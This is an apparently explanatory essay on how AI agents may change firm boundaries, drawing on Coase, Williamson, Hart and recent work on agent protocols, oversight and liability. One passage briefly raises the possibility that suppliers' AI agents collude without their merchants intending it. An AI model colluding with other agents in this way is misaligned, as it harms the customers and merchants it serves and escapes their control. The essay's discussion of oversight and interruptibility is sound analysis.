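# AI agents, the boundaries of firms and the place of oversight

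## Why firms exist, and what AI agents change

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist, how large they grow, and what they do themselves instead of buying from others. A car maker can press its own body panels or order them from a supplier, and a hospital can employ cleaners or hire a cleaning company. Economists call these choices make-or-buy decisions, and together they define a firm's boundary. The most influential explanation of where boundaries fall compares two kinds of cost. Transaction costs are the costs of using a market: finding a partner, bargaining, writing a contract, checking the work and enforcing the deal. Organising costs are the costs of getting the same work done inside a firm by directing, informing, motivating and monitoring people.

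An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a person or organisation, including dealing with other parties. Agents affect both dealings between firms and coordination within them. The same program can bargain with a supplier and pass instructions between departments, so it is not obvious whether firms will grow or shrink as agents spread. The outcome matters beyond economics because societies have long relied on firms as the place to supervise work, keep records of it and assign responsibility for it.

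### Coase's question

Economists of the 1930s described an economy coordinated by prices, without central direction. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where workers change departments because a manager orders it, not because of relative prices. He asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

Coase argued that firms exist because using prices has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this effort, but a buyer cannot know years ahead exactly what it will want, so the contract has to leave the details open. Employment handles both difficulties by replacing many contracts with one, under which the worker accepts the employer's directions within certain limits. Coase thought leaving the details open mattered more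 for labour than for goods, because the parties to a sale of goods can usually state the main points in advance. He rejected the view that firms exist to coordinate the division of labour, since prices already do that and it still has to be explained why a manager should replace them.

Coase gave two reasons why one giant firm does not produce everything, even though organising work within a firm saves the cost of using markets. He argued that each additional activity tends to be harder to manage than the last, and that managers of a growing firm make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

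Under this rule, new technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to enlarge firms because they reduce the cost of organising over distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using markets. If the telephone cuts the cost of using markets by more, firms get smaller. The dispute over AI agents is about which of these two costs they will cut by more.

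### Which transactions belong inside a firm

Coase's version of the theory was easy to abuse. Stanley Fischer complained in 1977 that a suitably chosen transaction cost could rationalise almost anything. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), Oliver Williamson accepted the complaint and tried to identify what makes some transactions costlier than others. He settled on uncertainty, frequency, and the extent to which a transaction requires durable investments that are worth less outside that relationship. He thought the last of these, now called asset specificity, was probably the most important. A buyer of standard office paper can switch suppliers tomorrow, and the supplier can sell the same paper to someone else. A supplier that has built a machine to make one customer's part can't switch customers so easily. Uncertainty makes this worse because unforeseen events force the two sides to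 renegotiate. Frequency matters because a special arrangement for governing the relationship is worth its cost only if the parties use it often.

The scheme assumes that people cannot foresee everything and that some will take advantage when something unforeseen happens. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how the relationship between a buyer and a supplier can change after they sign a contract. Many suppliers may bid at the outset, but once one of them has made investments specific to the customer, or has learned the customer's business on the job, the two depend on each other. Williamson expected common ownership to work better than a contract where that dependence is deep and disturbances are large. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software, where it implies that companies should develop highly firm-specific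 applications themselves and buy generic ones. Later research has tested this prediction at length.

Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can now demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. Economists use the term hold-up for cases like this, where one party uses the other's sunk, specific investment to force better terms. A plant owner who foresees hold-up may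 build midway between several mines and pay more for transport ever after, which may be a larger loss than the hold-up itself.

Hart developed the theory behind this example with Sanford Grossman and John Moore in the 1980s. In their theory, every real contract has gaps, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They called this right residual control and identified it with ownership. If the plant buys the mine, the plant's owner can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But a mine manager who used to own the mine then has less reason to look for good ideas. She could once put a good idea into practice and keep the gains, but as an employee she needs permission, and the new owner can demand a share. Whether the merger makes sense depends on whose investment matters more.

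### What keeps firms from growing without limit

The mine manager's lost motivation is one case of a general problem. Williamson asked why a large firm could not buy a small one, let it run exactly as before, and intervene only when that would bring a gain. If this worked, the combined firm would never do worse than the two separate firms, and repeated purchases would eventually bring the whole economy into a single firm. The scheme fails because nobody can enforce the promises it needs. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profit away from the acquired division. The division's managers no longer own its equipment and may neglect it, and neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove. Rewards therefore follow results more loosely inside firms than in markets.

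Managers' attention is also scarce. Dilip Mookherjee's survey *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) explains that a manager can oversee only a limited number of subordinates, known as the span of control. A firm that hires more workers must eventually add layers of managers, and each layer distorts the information that passes through it. For this last point, Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or drawing along a chain. A picture of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it, each working from the previous copy.

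Losses multiply as instructions pass down a firm's layers. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of an executive's instructions reach a middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so the worker receives 85.5% of them. In general, if each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions, the bottom layer of a firm with *n* layers carries out *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. If *a* is 0.9, a firm with a workforce of a hundred has three layers and carries out 81% when each manager oversees ten people. When each oversees five, the firm needs four layers and carries out about 73%, unless the closer supervision raises *a* enough to compensate.

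In Williamson's model, the best size for a firm is finite as long as *a* is below 1, and grows without bound as *a* approaches 1. The model takes *a* as given, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that software that copies messages perfectly would let firms grow without limit. Mookherjee reports that economists have tried for decades to derive the loss of control from managers' incentives and have not fully succeeded.

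### The costs that agents can lower

AI agents could make markets much cheaper to use, because learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are mostly work with words and records. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents could do all of this work at very low marginal cost. An agent can compare quotes from many suppliers at once, where a human buyer would stop after a few. It can also keep monitoring a supplier's performance long after a person would have moved on to other work.

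AI agents may also lower the costs of organising work inside a firm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that the classic limits on firm size seem to be human limits. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people dislike work, so firms pay to motivate and supervise them; developers can at least try to design agents that do not shirk. An agent could also turn a general instruction into assignments for each team, or read every file in a department when a human supervisor would read only a sample.

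AI agents leave some costs in place and add others, both within firms and across markets. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, just as the power plant could not list every impurity in coal, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Some monitoring is therefore still needed. Groups of agents also bring coordination costs. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) includes among these the handoffs between agents, the detail lost when one agent summarises a task for another, the gradual drift of meaning, and the work of verifying the result. Meaning can drift when each agent works from the previous agent's summary instead of the original, much as Bartlett's owl turned into a cat.

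Hart's theory concerns control over things rather than people. Buying the mine is worth little if its manager is irreplaceable and can still threaten to quit. An AI agent is a thing in this sense, and a firm that owns one can copy it, alter it or switch it off. Many firms, however, will not own their agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build their own models, from companies such as Harvey and Sierra, which adapt other firms' models for particular uses. A business that rents an agent has the rights its contract grants, and whoever controls the underlying model decides much of the rest. A firm that rebuilds its operations around a rented agent may therefore end up like the power plant, dependent on a supplier it does not control.

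### An insurer's claims

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to handle its claims in-house or hire a specialist contractor that serves several insurers. Production means reading each claim, assessing the damage and working out the payment. In-house, production costs 100 and organising the staff costs 30. The contractor can do the production for 90, but finding the contractor, agreeing fees, specifying what counts as a properly handled claim, checking files and settling disputes costs another 50. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that AI agents change only the coordination costs, which are the 30 and the 50.

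| Situation | Make | Buy | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 + 30 = 130 | 90 + 50 = 140 | Make |
| Organising and transacting both fall by 60% | 100 + 12 = 112 | 90 + 20 = 110 | Buy |
| Organising falls by 80%, transacting by 40% | 100 + 6 = 106 | 90 + 30 = 120 | Make |

The same technology sends the work out of the firm in one case and keeps it inside in the other, depending on how far the cost of transacting falls relative to the cost of organising, as Coase noted in his footnote. A 60% cut saves 30 on the market side but only 18 inside the firm, because transacting cost more to begin with. If both costs fall by the same percentage, the insurer switches to the contractor once the cuts pass 50%. If the cost of organising falls by 80%, the cost of transacting has to fall by more than 68% before buying is cheaper.

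Production costs matter more as coordination gets cheaper. If coordination were free, the insurer would hire the contractor, whose production cost is 90 compared with 100 in-house. But agents may handle claims as well as coordinate the people who do. If that cut the in-house production cost to 90 while the contractor's stayed the same, the contractor would lose its advantage. The work would then stay in-house if both coordination costs fell by the same percentage.

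Scholars who accept this approach disagree about where it leads. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will shrink as markets become cheaper to use, except where specific investments hold activities together. Hadfield and Koh describe how cheaper coordination could instead produce a few very large firms. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes between who does the work and who must defend the result.

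### Oversight, accountability and audit

Oversight means watching what agents do, with the power to correct or stop them. Accountability belongs to the party that holds the evidence, reviews the work, signs it off and answers for it. An audit is a check of records or conduct by someone who did not do the work. Each can exist without the others. For example, an auditor may find an error but have no power to stop it, and a company may answer for work that nobody there watched. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on managing the risks of agents, lists traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles.

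In practice, all three have usually been attached to the firm, partly for legal reasons. The law treats a registered company as a person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so an injured customer can claim against the company without working out which employee made the mistake. The employment contract gives managers the right to direct the work, and ownership lets them decide what the contract leaves open, so the firm that answers for the work can also intervene in it. The firm also keeps the records, so outsiders with legal authority know where to look. Hadfield and Koh note, for example, that tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records and that drug makers have to admit inspectors to their plants.

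The firm's boundary also determines which disputes reach a judge. Courts hear disputes between companies over price, delay and quality, but Williamson notes that they refuse to hear the same disputes between two divisions of one company. The firm has the final say on its internal disputes, except where its conduct harms outsiders. A merger can therefore take a class of disputes out of public view. Auditing does not depend on common ownership, since Williamson counts disclosure and auditing among the assurances that let separate firms trust each other enough to trade.

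AI agents have no legal standing of this kind. When the insurer's contractor uses an agent that wrongly refuses a claim, the policyholder has a contract with the insurer, but the power to correct the agent may lie with the contractor or the company that built the model. Hadfield and Koh consider two remedies. Lawmakers could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company that is liable for all the agent's actions, though courts seldom hold anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Lawmakers could instead make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations, but each agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

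## The case for markets of many small firms and agents

Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap and capable agents to significantly change how much firms make themselves and how much they buy, but they do not say which will increase. Most of their chapter is about consumers and online platforms, so the case for smaller firms rests on the mechanisms they describe there rather than on evidence about firms.

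Bargaining is one way AI agents could help small firms compete. People want to finish negotiating because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early and haggle with many sellers at once. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027. They also expect agents to give people who seldom trade the bargaining power of those who trade all the time. A large company's purchasing department already has the experience that a firm of three people lacks, so cheap agents would remove one advantage of being large.

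Some trades never happen because arranging them costs more than they are worth. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild expects agents to make many of these trades possible. Shahidi and colleagues predict that agents will catch on first in high-stakes markets such as housing and recruitment, where people already hire intermediaries. Rothschild finds this convincing while agents assist with existing ways of working. Once businesses rebuild their operations around agents, the gains may come from very large numbers of small trades, such as pieces of content sold to machines for less than a cent. Firms could then outsource tasks that are far too small to justify a contract today.

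Small sellers benefit only if agents can reach them. Rothschild says large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating freely with the businesses they host, which would make it hard for customers to leave. Businesses and consumers also have a reason to stay, because the platform controls who gets in and limits what can go wrong. Rothschild adds that an agent that completes a purchase needs a stricter test than one that only presents options, because a misunderstanding then costs the user money. A firm that lets agents hire its suppliers would be relying on agents that complete purchases, which are the riskier kind.

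Shahidi and colleagues caution that when agents make applying for a job almost effortless, each applicant gains by applying more widely, but employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. A company inviting bids from suppliers could have the same trouble. The researchers also warn that sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. Some remedies deliberately restore a transaction cost. For example, the network company Cloudflare lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages.

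Easier search could even concentrate sales. In *The economics of agents*, Cowen (2026) quotes a note by Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, who is unsure whether agents will spread purchases among sellers that suit different tastes or all choose the same product. If they all choose the same one, its maker will grow. Cowen adds that suppliers' agents may collude, possibly without the merchants intending it.

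### What a shared protocol does

Easy bargaining is of little use if the buyer's software cannot connect to the seller's. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes this problem in 2024, when every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these connections. The owner of a database or tool puts a program called a server in front of it, and any AI application that follows the protocol can use that database or tool. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares MCP to USB-C, the plug that replaced separate cables for different phones and laptops.

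Another protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers dealings between agents. Agents publish cards that other agents read before handing over work (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). The insurer's agent could use A2A to find a contractor's agent, send it a claim and receive an assessment. The contractor's agent could use MCP to read the policy file.

Firms will hesitate to depend on outside suppliers if the connection to them may break. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, reports that since July 2026 MCP has guaranteed at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body, in December 2025. A2A followed in August 2026, backed by more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

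*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many rival agent protocols, including three that share the initials ACP. However, *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that developers have largely converged on MCP for access to tools and A2A for communication between agents.

### Counting connections and checks

In *The Headless Firm*, Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek model how shared protocols affect firms. They disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses that use agents. Headless software has no screen of its own and does its work when other programs call on it. Klein and Wieczorek picture an economy shaped like an hourglass. At the top, an interface adapts to each user and turns requests into plans. In the middle, a thin layer of shared protocols routes the work and checks it against rules. At the bottom, many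 narrow specialists compete to do the work.

Their model divides the total cost of coordination into three parts:

coordination cost = integration + verification + governance

Integration means building and maintaining connections between providers. Verification means checking that results are correct and follow policy. Governance covers audits and checks on how work was routed.

The cost of integration depends on the number of connections. If *n* providers each connect directly to every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, or 1,225 for 50 providers. If each provider instead connects once to a shared protocol, 50 providers need 50 connections. Adding a fifty-first provider would take 50 new connections without the protocol and one with it.

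The figure of 1,225 is a worst case, in which all 50 of a company's suppliers connect to one another. They rarely need to, and if each connects only to the company's own system, there are just 50 connections to begin with. A firm can also impose a common format on its own departments, and MCP works as well between departments as between companies. Counting connections therefore shows that dividing work into separate parts has become cheaper, whether one firm owns the parts or several do.

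Asset specificity is a better reason to think that protocols favour markets. A supplier that builds a connection for one customer's system has made an investment specific to that customer. If it connects to a shared protocol instead, the same connection works with every customer that uses the protocol, so the supplier can leave and the customer can replace the supplier.

Verification decides whether the hourglass holds together. For a task that involves *k* providers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

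*b* × *k*ᵞ + *d* × *q* × *k*²

where *b* and *d* are constants. The term with *k*ᵞ covers checks on each provider's own work. If γ is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than the number of providers. At γ = 0.5, for example, four times as many providers cost only twice as much to check. Klein and Wieczorek expect this where the same tests can be reused on many different tasks. The term with *k*² covers checks that the providers' results agree with one another, for instance that a payment matches both the damage assessment and the limits of the policy. At worst someone has to compare every pair of providers, so this cost grows with the square of their number. The chance that a task needs such checks is *q*.

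The table below uses invented values, with *b* and *d* equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.5.

| Chance that results must agree (*q*) | Cost with 4 providers | Cost with 16 providers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| 1% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 | 29.6 | 8 times |

A γ below 1 is therefore not enough. If one task in ten needs its results reconciled, checking four times as many providers costs eight times as much. Klein and Wieczorek accept this limit. They expect the hourglass to suit research, analysis and drafting sales messages, where people can easily review the output and undo mistakes, but not core ledgers, payment settlement or safety-critical control systems. They also acknowledge that they assert γ is below 1 without deriving it.

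Klein and Wieczorek give governance less attention. They assume that it costs the same per task with or without the hourglass, so it doesn't affect the comparison. That assumption is questionable, because auditing work spread across 50 owners may well cost more than auditing the same work under one.

The model predicts that in a mature market, connecting one more provider should take about the same effort however many there already are. It also predicts that the cost of coordination per task should stay roughly stable as providers multiply, and a sharp rise would mean that the hourglass was failing. Klein and Wieczorek suggest testing these predictions with developers' work logs, ideally by comparing companies that adopt shared protocols with those that keep building custom connections. They also warn that most business processes exist only in people's habits and in sequences of clicks, so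 nobody can yet measure all the quantities in the model. Their evidence so far is anecdotal: new tools often take little work to connect through MCP, and companies can swap one search provider for another without changing what users see. A large firm that ran all its own agents could report the same, so this evidence doesn't favor a market of many small firms.

### Four routes back to large organisations

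Klein and Wieczorek predict a few massive orchestrators and many small specialists, with integrated firms in between struggling to survive. An orchestrator is an AI system that takes a user's request, chooses which outside services to call and assembles the result. An owner that also controls identity, reputation or prices may stop acting as a neutral go-between and start charging for access. Klein and Wieczorek hope that open standards will reduce this risk, but Hydari and Muzaffar argue in *Going Headless?* (2026) that open protocols leave the orchestrator's power intact.

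Work could also return to large organisations because of how people use these systems. Users learn where things are on a screen, so an interface that rearranges itself for every task may give them more to work out than before. Klein and Wieczorek therefore want some parts of the interface to stay fixed.

Mistakes set a minimum cost for using agents. In the model, the cost of an agent's action is the cost of computing plus the expected cost of mistakes. Suppose a mishandled claim costs the insurer 20,000 on average and an agent mishandles one claim in a thousand. The expected cost of mistakes is then 20 per claim, and cheaper computing does not reduce it. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but each mistake costs more when the agent handles something more valuable.

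Someone has to bear that cost, which gives some mid-sized firms a way to survive. Klein and Wieczorek expect them to become "trust boutiques", which leave the work to agents and charge for taking responsibility for it. They worry most that an orchestrator will take over this business as well. One company would then control the routing of work and carry the liability for it, much like the integrated firms that the hourglass was supposed to replace.

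### Local knowledge and bargaining at scale

An older argument for markets comes from Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that central planners can never gather all the knowledge of particular circumstances scattered among individuals, whereas prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. Klein and Wieczorek apply this to companies, arguing that no head office, human or AI, can process everything it would need to run a large and fast-changing organisation, and that independent specialists respond sooner to changes in their own field.

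Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the argument beyond firms to conflicts that governments usually settle with general rules. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks diesel trucks for a fee to use the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a longer route and chooses the cheaper option. In another, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, and any one of them could hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that their agents combine the lowest sums the homeowners would accept into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Reputation scores and payments held in escrow until both sides have done their part would enforce most deals without a lawsuit. The idea has official backing in Britain, where the research agency ARIA published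 a programme thesis by Obadia (2026) in which agents negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

Krier's argument is about pollution, noise and planning disputes, and it applies only partly to firms. Agents could help the power plant and the coal mine write a longer contract that covers more of the impurities in coal, and revise it in seconds when a new impurity turned up. But hold-up comes from a lack of alternatives, and faster bargaining would not give the plant another source of cheap coal.

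The argument from local knowledge may also favor larger firms. Krier expects agents to turn unspoken wishes, such as how much quiet a newborn's parents need, into explicit prices that machines can read. Knowledge in that form can reach a head office as easily as a market. Economists who expect larger firms build on this possibility.

### Where oversight would sit

If many small firms and agents share a piece of work, no single manager can watch all of it. Klein and Wieczorek would put much of the oversight in the protocol layer, where software would check each proposed action against the client's rules and record it. A person would see a preview of any irreversible action and have to confirm it before the agent could proceed. The orchestrator could also withdraw the authority of an agent that broke a safety rule, so whoever runs the orchestrator would have the power to stop an agent.

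Reputation would replace some of the work that managers do now. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, which gives providers a reason to build loyal ones. Shahidi and colleagues want to attach reputations and verified credentials to digital identities. They point out that otherwise someone banned from a platform for running a malicious agent can open another account.

These identity checks are the least finished part of the scheme. Edwards, who runs two companies in the field, finds many competing ways to verify who an agent is and what authority it has, but no clear winner. The most downloaded, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, can establish which agent is making a request, but not whom it acts for or what that person authorised. Trent argues that the problem gets worse when one agent passes a task to another, because it may be impossible for the system that finally receives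 the request to determine whose permission it carries. If the insurer's contractor passed a claim to a second agent, which then called on a third, a record of which software made the last request would not show who had approved the refusal.

Insurers and trust boutiques would cover the losses that remain. An insurer has good reason to demand tests and records before it covers an agent, and to charge more for one that often fails. But it can set a price only if it knows who would be liable for a mistake. Shahidi and colleagues report that this is still disputed, and that liability could fall on the person who delegated the task, the person who acted on the result, or the company that built or deployed the agent. Klein and Wieczorek also expect a trust boutique to need far fewer people than the work itself once did, so such a firm could be accountable for thousands of decisions that none of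 its staff had looked at.

Krier keeps the state as the last resort. Courts would still enforce agreements when one side refused to pay, and elected governments would still set people's initial rights, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise. The law would also forbid some actions outright. Krier concedes that markets of agents can do little to stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, because such a person can't be bargained with.

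### If coordination gets cheaper inside firms too

The main objection is that agents also make large firms easier to run. Hadfield and Koh describe how agents could reduce the cost of keeping very different capabilities in one firm. A few large firms that operate across many industries might then quite suddenly replace many specialised ones.

Klein and Wieczorek accept the mechanism in Williamson's model of lost control, in which better monitoring raises the best size for a firm, but they object that the model treats what a firm needs to know as fixed. In medicine, law, compliance and software, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a firm that does everything itself has to keep rewriting its tools and procedures. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients and update its agent without waiting for the rest of an organisation. Clients can also drop a poor supplier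 faster than a company can reform a weak department. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect firms to break up in fast-moving fields and to grow in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing.

A contractor can spread its costs across many clients. When insurance law changes, a contractor that serves ten insurers has to update its agent only once, while ten insurers working separately would each have to update their own. This is a reason to buy the work, but it does not imply that the seller will be small, because a specialist with hundreds of clients may become a very large company.

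Other parts of the reply are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Klein and Wieczorek argue elsewhere in it that agents make it cheap for companies to build narrow tools for themselves and discard them when needs change, which weakens the claim that in-house tools are too expensive to keep current. They also expect specialists to gain a lasting advantage from what they learn in a client's emails, contracts and negotiations, which rivals cannot easily copy. A client could not quickly drop a supplier that had learned its business on the job, and Williamson expected common ownership to do better when a client depends on a supplier in this way.

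Klein and Wieczorek do not measure how fast knowledge becomes outdated in any industry or test their forecast against data on firm sizes. Still, their reply establishes that cheaper management need not make every firm larger. It is most convincing for work that changes often, is easy to check and requires the supplier to learn little about the client. Looking up current regulations fits that description much better than handling an insurer's disputed claims.

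## The case for larger, more integrated firms

Hayek's argument for markets depends on knowledge staying with the people on the spot. If a head office could learn what they know, it could make and coordinate their decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI makes this increasingly feasible. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The slides from their September 2025 presentation list Hitzig as working at both OpenAI and Harvard.

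### A headquarters and two managers

The model builds on Hart's theory, in which contracts have gaps and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contracts don't cover. A headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. Each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it earns, so they all do too little. The question is which pattern of ownership leads them to make more effort.

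What each party receives depends on what it could produce without the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, a rule that lets the parties join one by one in every possible order and pays each the average of what it adds. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. Under these rules, a manager who puts in some extra effort receives:

- a third of what the effort adds when all three parties work together
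- a sixth of what it adds when the manager works with headquarters alone
- half of what it adds when the manager works alone.

All three work together in the end. The other two cases matter because the parties could fall back on them if talks failed, and ownership changes both.

If headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together even when it has reached a deal with only one manager. Running them together multiplies the value of that manager's effort by λ, the coordination gain. But a manager who walks out earns nothing, because headquarters keeps the café. If the managers own the cafés, a deal between headquarters and one of them covers only one café, so there is no coordination gain. But a manager who walks out still earns a fraction α of what the effort would have added with headquarters' help. A high α means managers can do well without the chain.

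Let *v* be what the extra effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and one café. Leaving out the first share, which is the same either way, the manager receives λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to work when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, central ownership produces more overall. For example, if *v* is 12 and α is 0.5, a manager who owns the café gets 2 + 3 = 5 from the extra effort, and a manager who does not gets 2λ. The coordination gain, λ, therefore has to exceed 2.5, so running the cafés together must make a manager's effort more than two and a half times as valuable. If managers could earn nothing alone, any coordination gain would be enough. Central ownership can still produce more overall even if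 the condition fails, provided headquarters' own effort matters enough.

### Knowledge that cannot leave the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point. They assume that only a café's manager can hold the local knowledge needed to run it, and that the café is useless to anyone without that knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it cannot use one manager's café in a deal with the other, so it has nothing to coordinate and λ drops out. In the example, the manager's extra effort now earns 2 under central ownership and still earns 5 under local ownership. Headquarters' own incentives are the same in both cases, so local ownership is better, however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be.

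AI reverses this result if it can separate the knowledge from the person. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI makes old paper records searchable, learns skills that experts cannot explain from recordings of them at work, and finds patterns that nobody knew about. A head office with detailed sales data may know as much about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream as the shopkeeper does. Once the head office can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

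Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs observe in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a trained model, like a person, has knowledge that it can't put into words, but that copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, passes this knowledge to another machine without any explanation. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared.

The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in DBx (2026), disagrees. It cites Hayek and argues that productive knowledge is too tacit, local and fleeting for a central intelligence to gather. The fleeting nature of knowledge may be the hardest part for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig to answer. Recorded expertise goes out of date, so headquarters needs a steady supply from people on the spot, who may hold back if sharing what they know makes them easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives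 to invest in their own skills.

Knowledge can also move outwards. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work often follows a manual. A restaurant owner with capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. That would raise α in the model, and if α rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the coordination gain would have to exceed 3.4 instead of 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move this way, but reply that centralisation still wins where λ is high and α is low. That reply only restates the condition and doesn't address Goldfarb's point that AI may raise α.

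### How many cafés headquarters can handle

Even a head office with all the relevant knowledge might be unable to use it, because one mind can consider only so much at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their units. Central ownership brings the coordination gain only for those *K* units. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

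λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten units and α at 0.5, the second bracket comes to about 1.61. The gain needed then depends on how many units headquarters can process:

| Units headquarters can process (*K*), out of 10 | Coordination gain needed (λ) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Doubling headquarters' capacity, *K*, halves the gain needed to justify central ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* because models can now take in hundreds of pages or more at once, look up facts in very large databases, and produce answers faster and more cheaply. Once *K* reaches *N*, more capacity makes no difference, and the outcome depends only on λ and α.

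The extended model makes the disputed assumption that a deal between headquarters and several, but not all, of the independent owners produces no coordination gain. *The Headless Firm* expects shared protocols to coordinate separate owners. If they do, part of the gain is available without a merger.

### The limits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept

Some knowledge may stay local for a long time. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, people are still better at some physical tasks, at reading faces and voices, and often at handling rare cases, for which a model has little data. One example is a radiologist's experience of unusual scans, where a mistake can do the most harm.

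Distance would matter even if AI made every decision. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. In trading or combat, even a delay of milliseconds can be too long. Contracts between machines would also have gaps, so agents far from the centre might need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

Laws and preferences could also keep decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a firm from pooling its data, and many people will still want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect all these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although they allow that local decisions may work better during upheaval. They support the forecast with evidence that industries have become more concentrated. Much of this evidence comes from retailers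 such as Walmart, and it concerns earlier information technology.

### Learning once and copying everywhere

A firm may also grow because its costs fall as it does more work. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents produce data as they work and the firm uses the data to improve them. They expect agents to keep improving with amounts of data that would overwhelm a person. Human workers learn on the job too, but each has to be taught separately. If one of an insurer's agents found a way to spot forged repair bills, the insurer could give the method to all its other agents at once.

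This is an argument for size, but it leaves open which firms will be large. A contractor that handles claims for ten insurers sees more claims than any one of them, so its agents could learn fastest. The case for integration rests more on Hadfield and Koh's argument about scope. An agent trained in one industry may also be good at work in another, which gives its owner a reason to enter both. *The Headless Firm* argues that firms are unlikely to keep such advantages, because general models improve faster than any single firm can adapt its own, so in-house tools lose their value.

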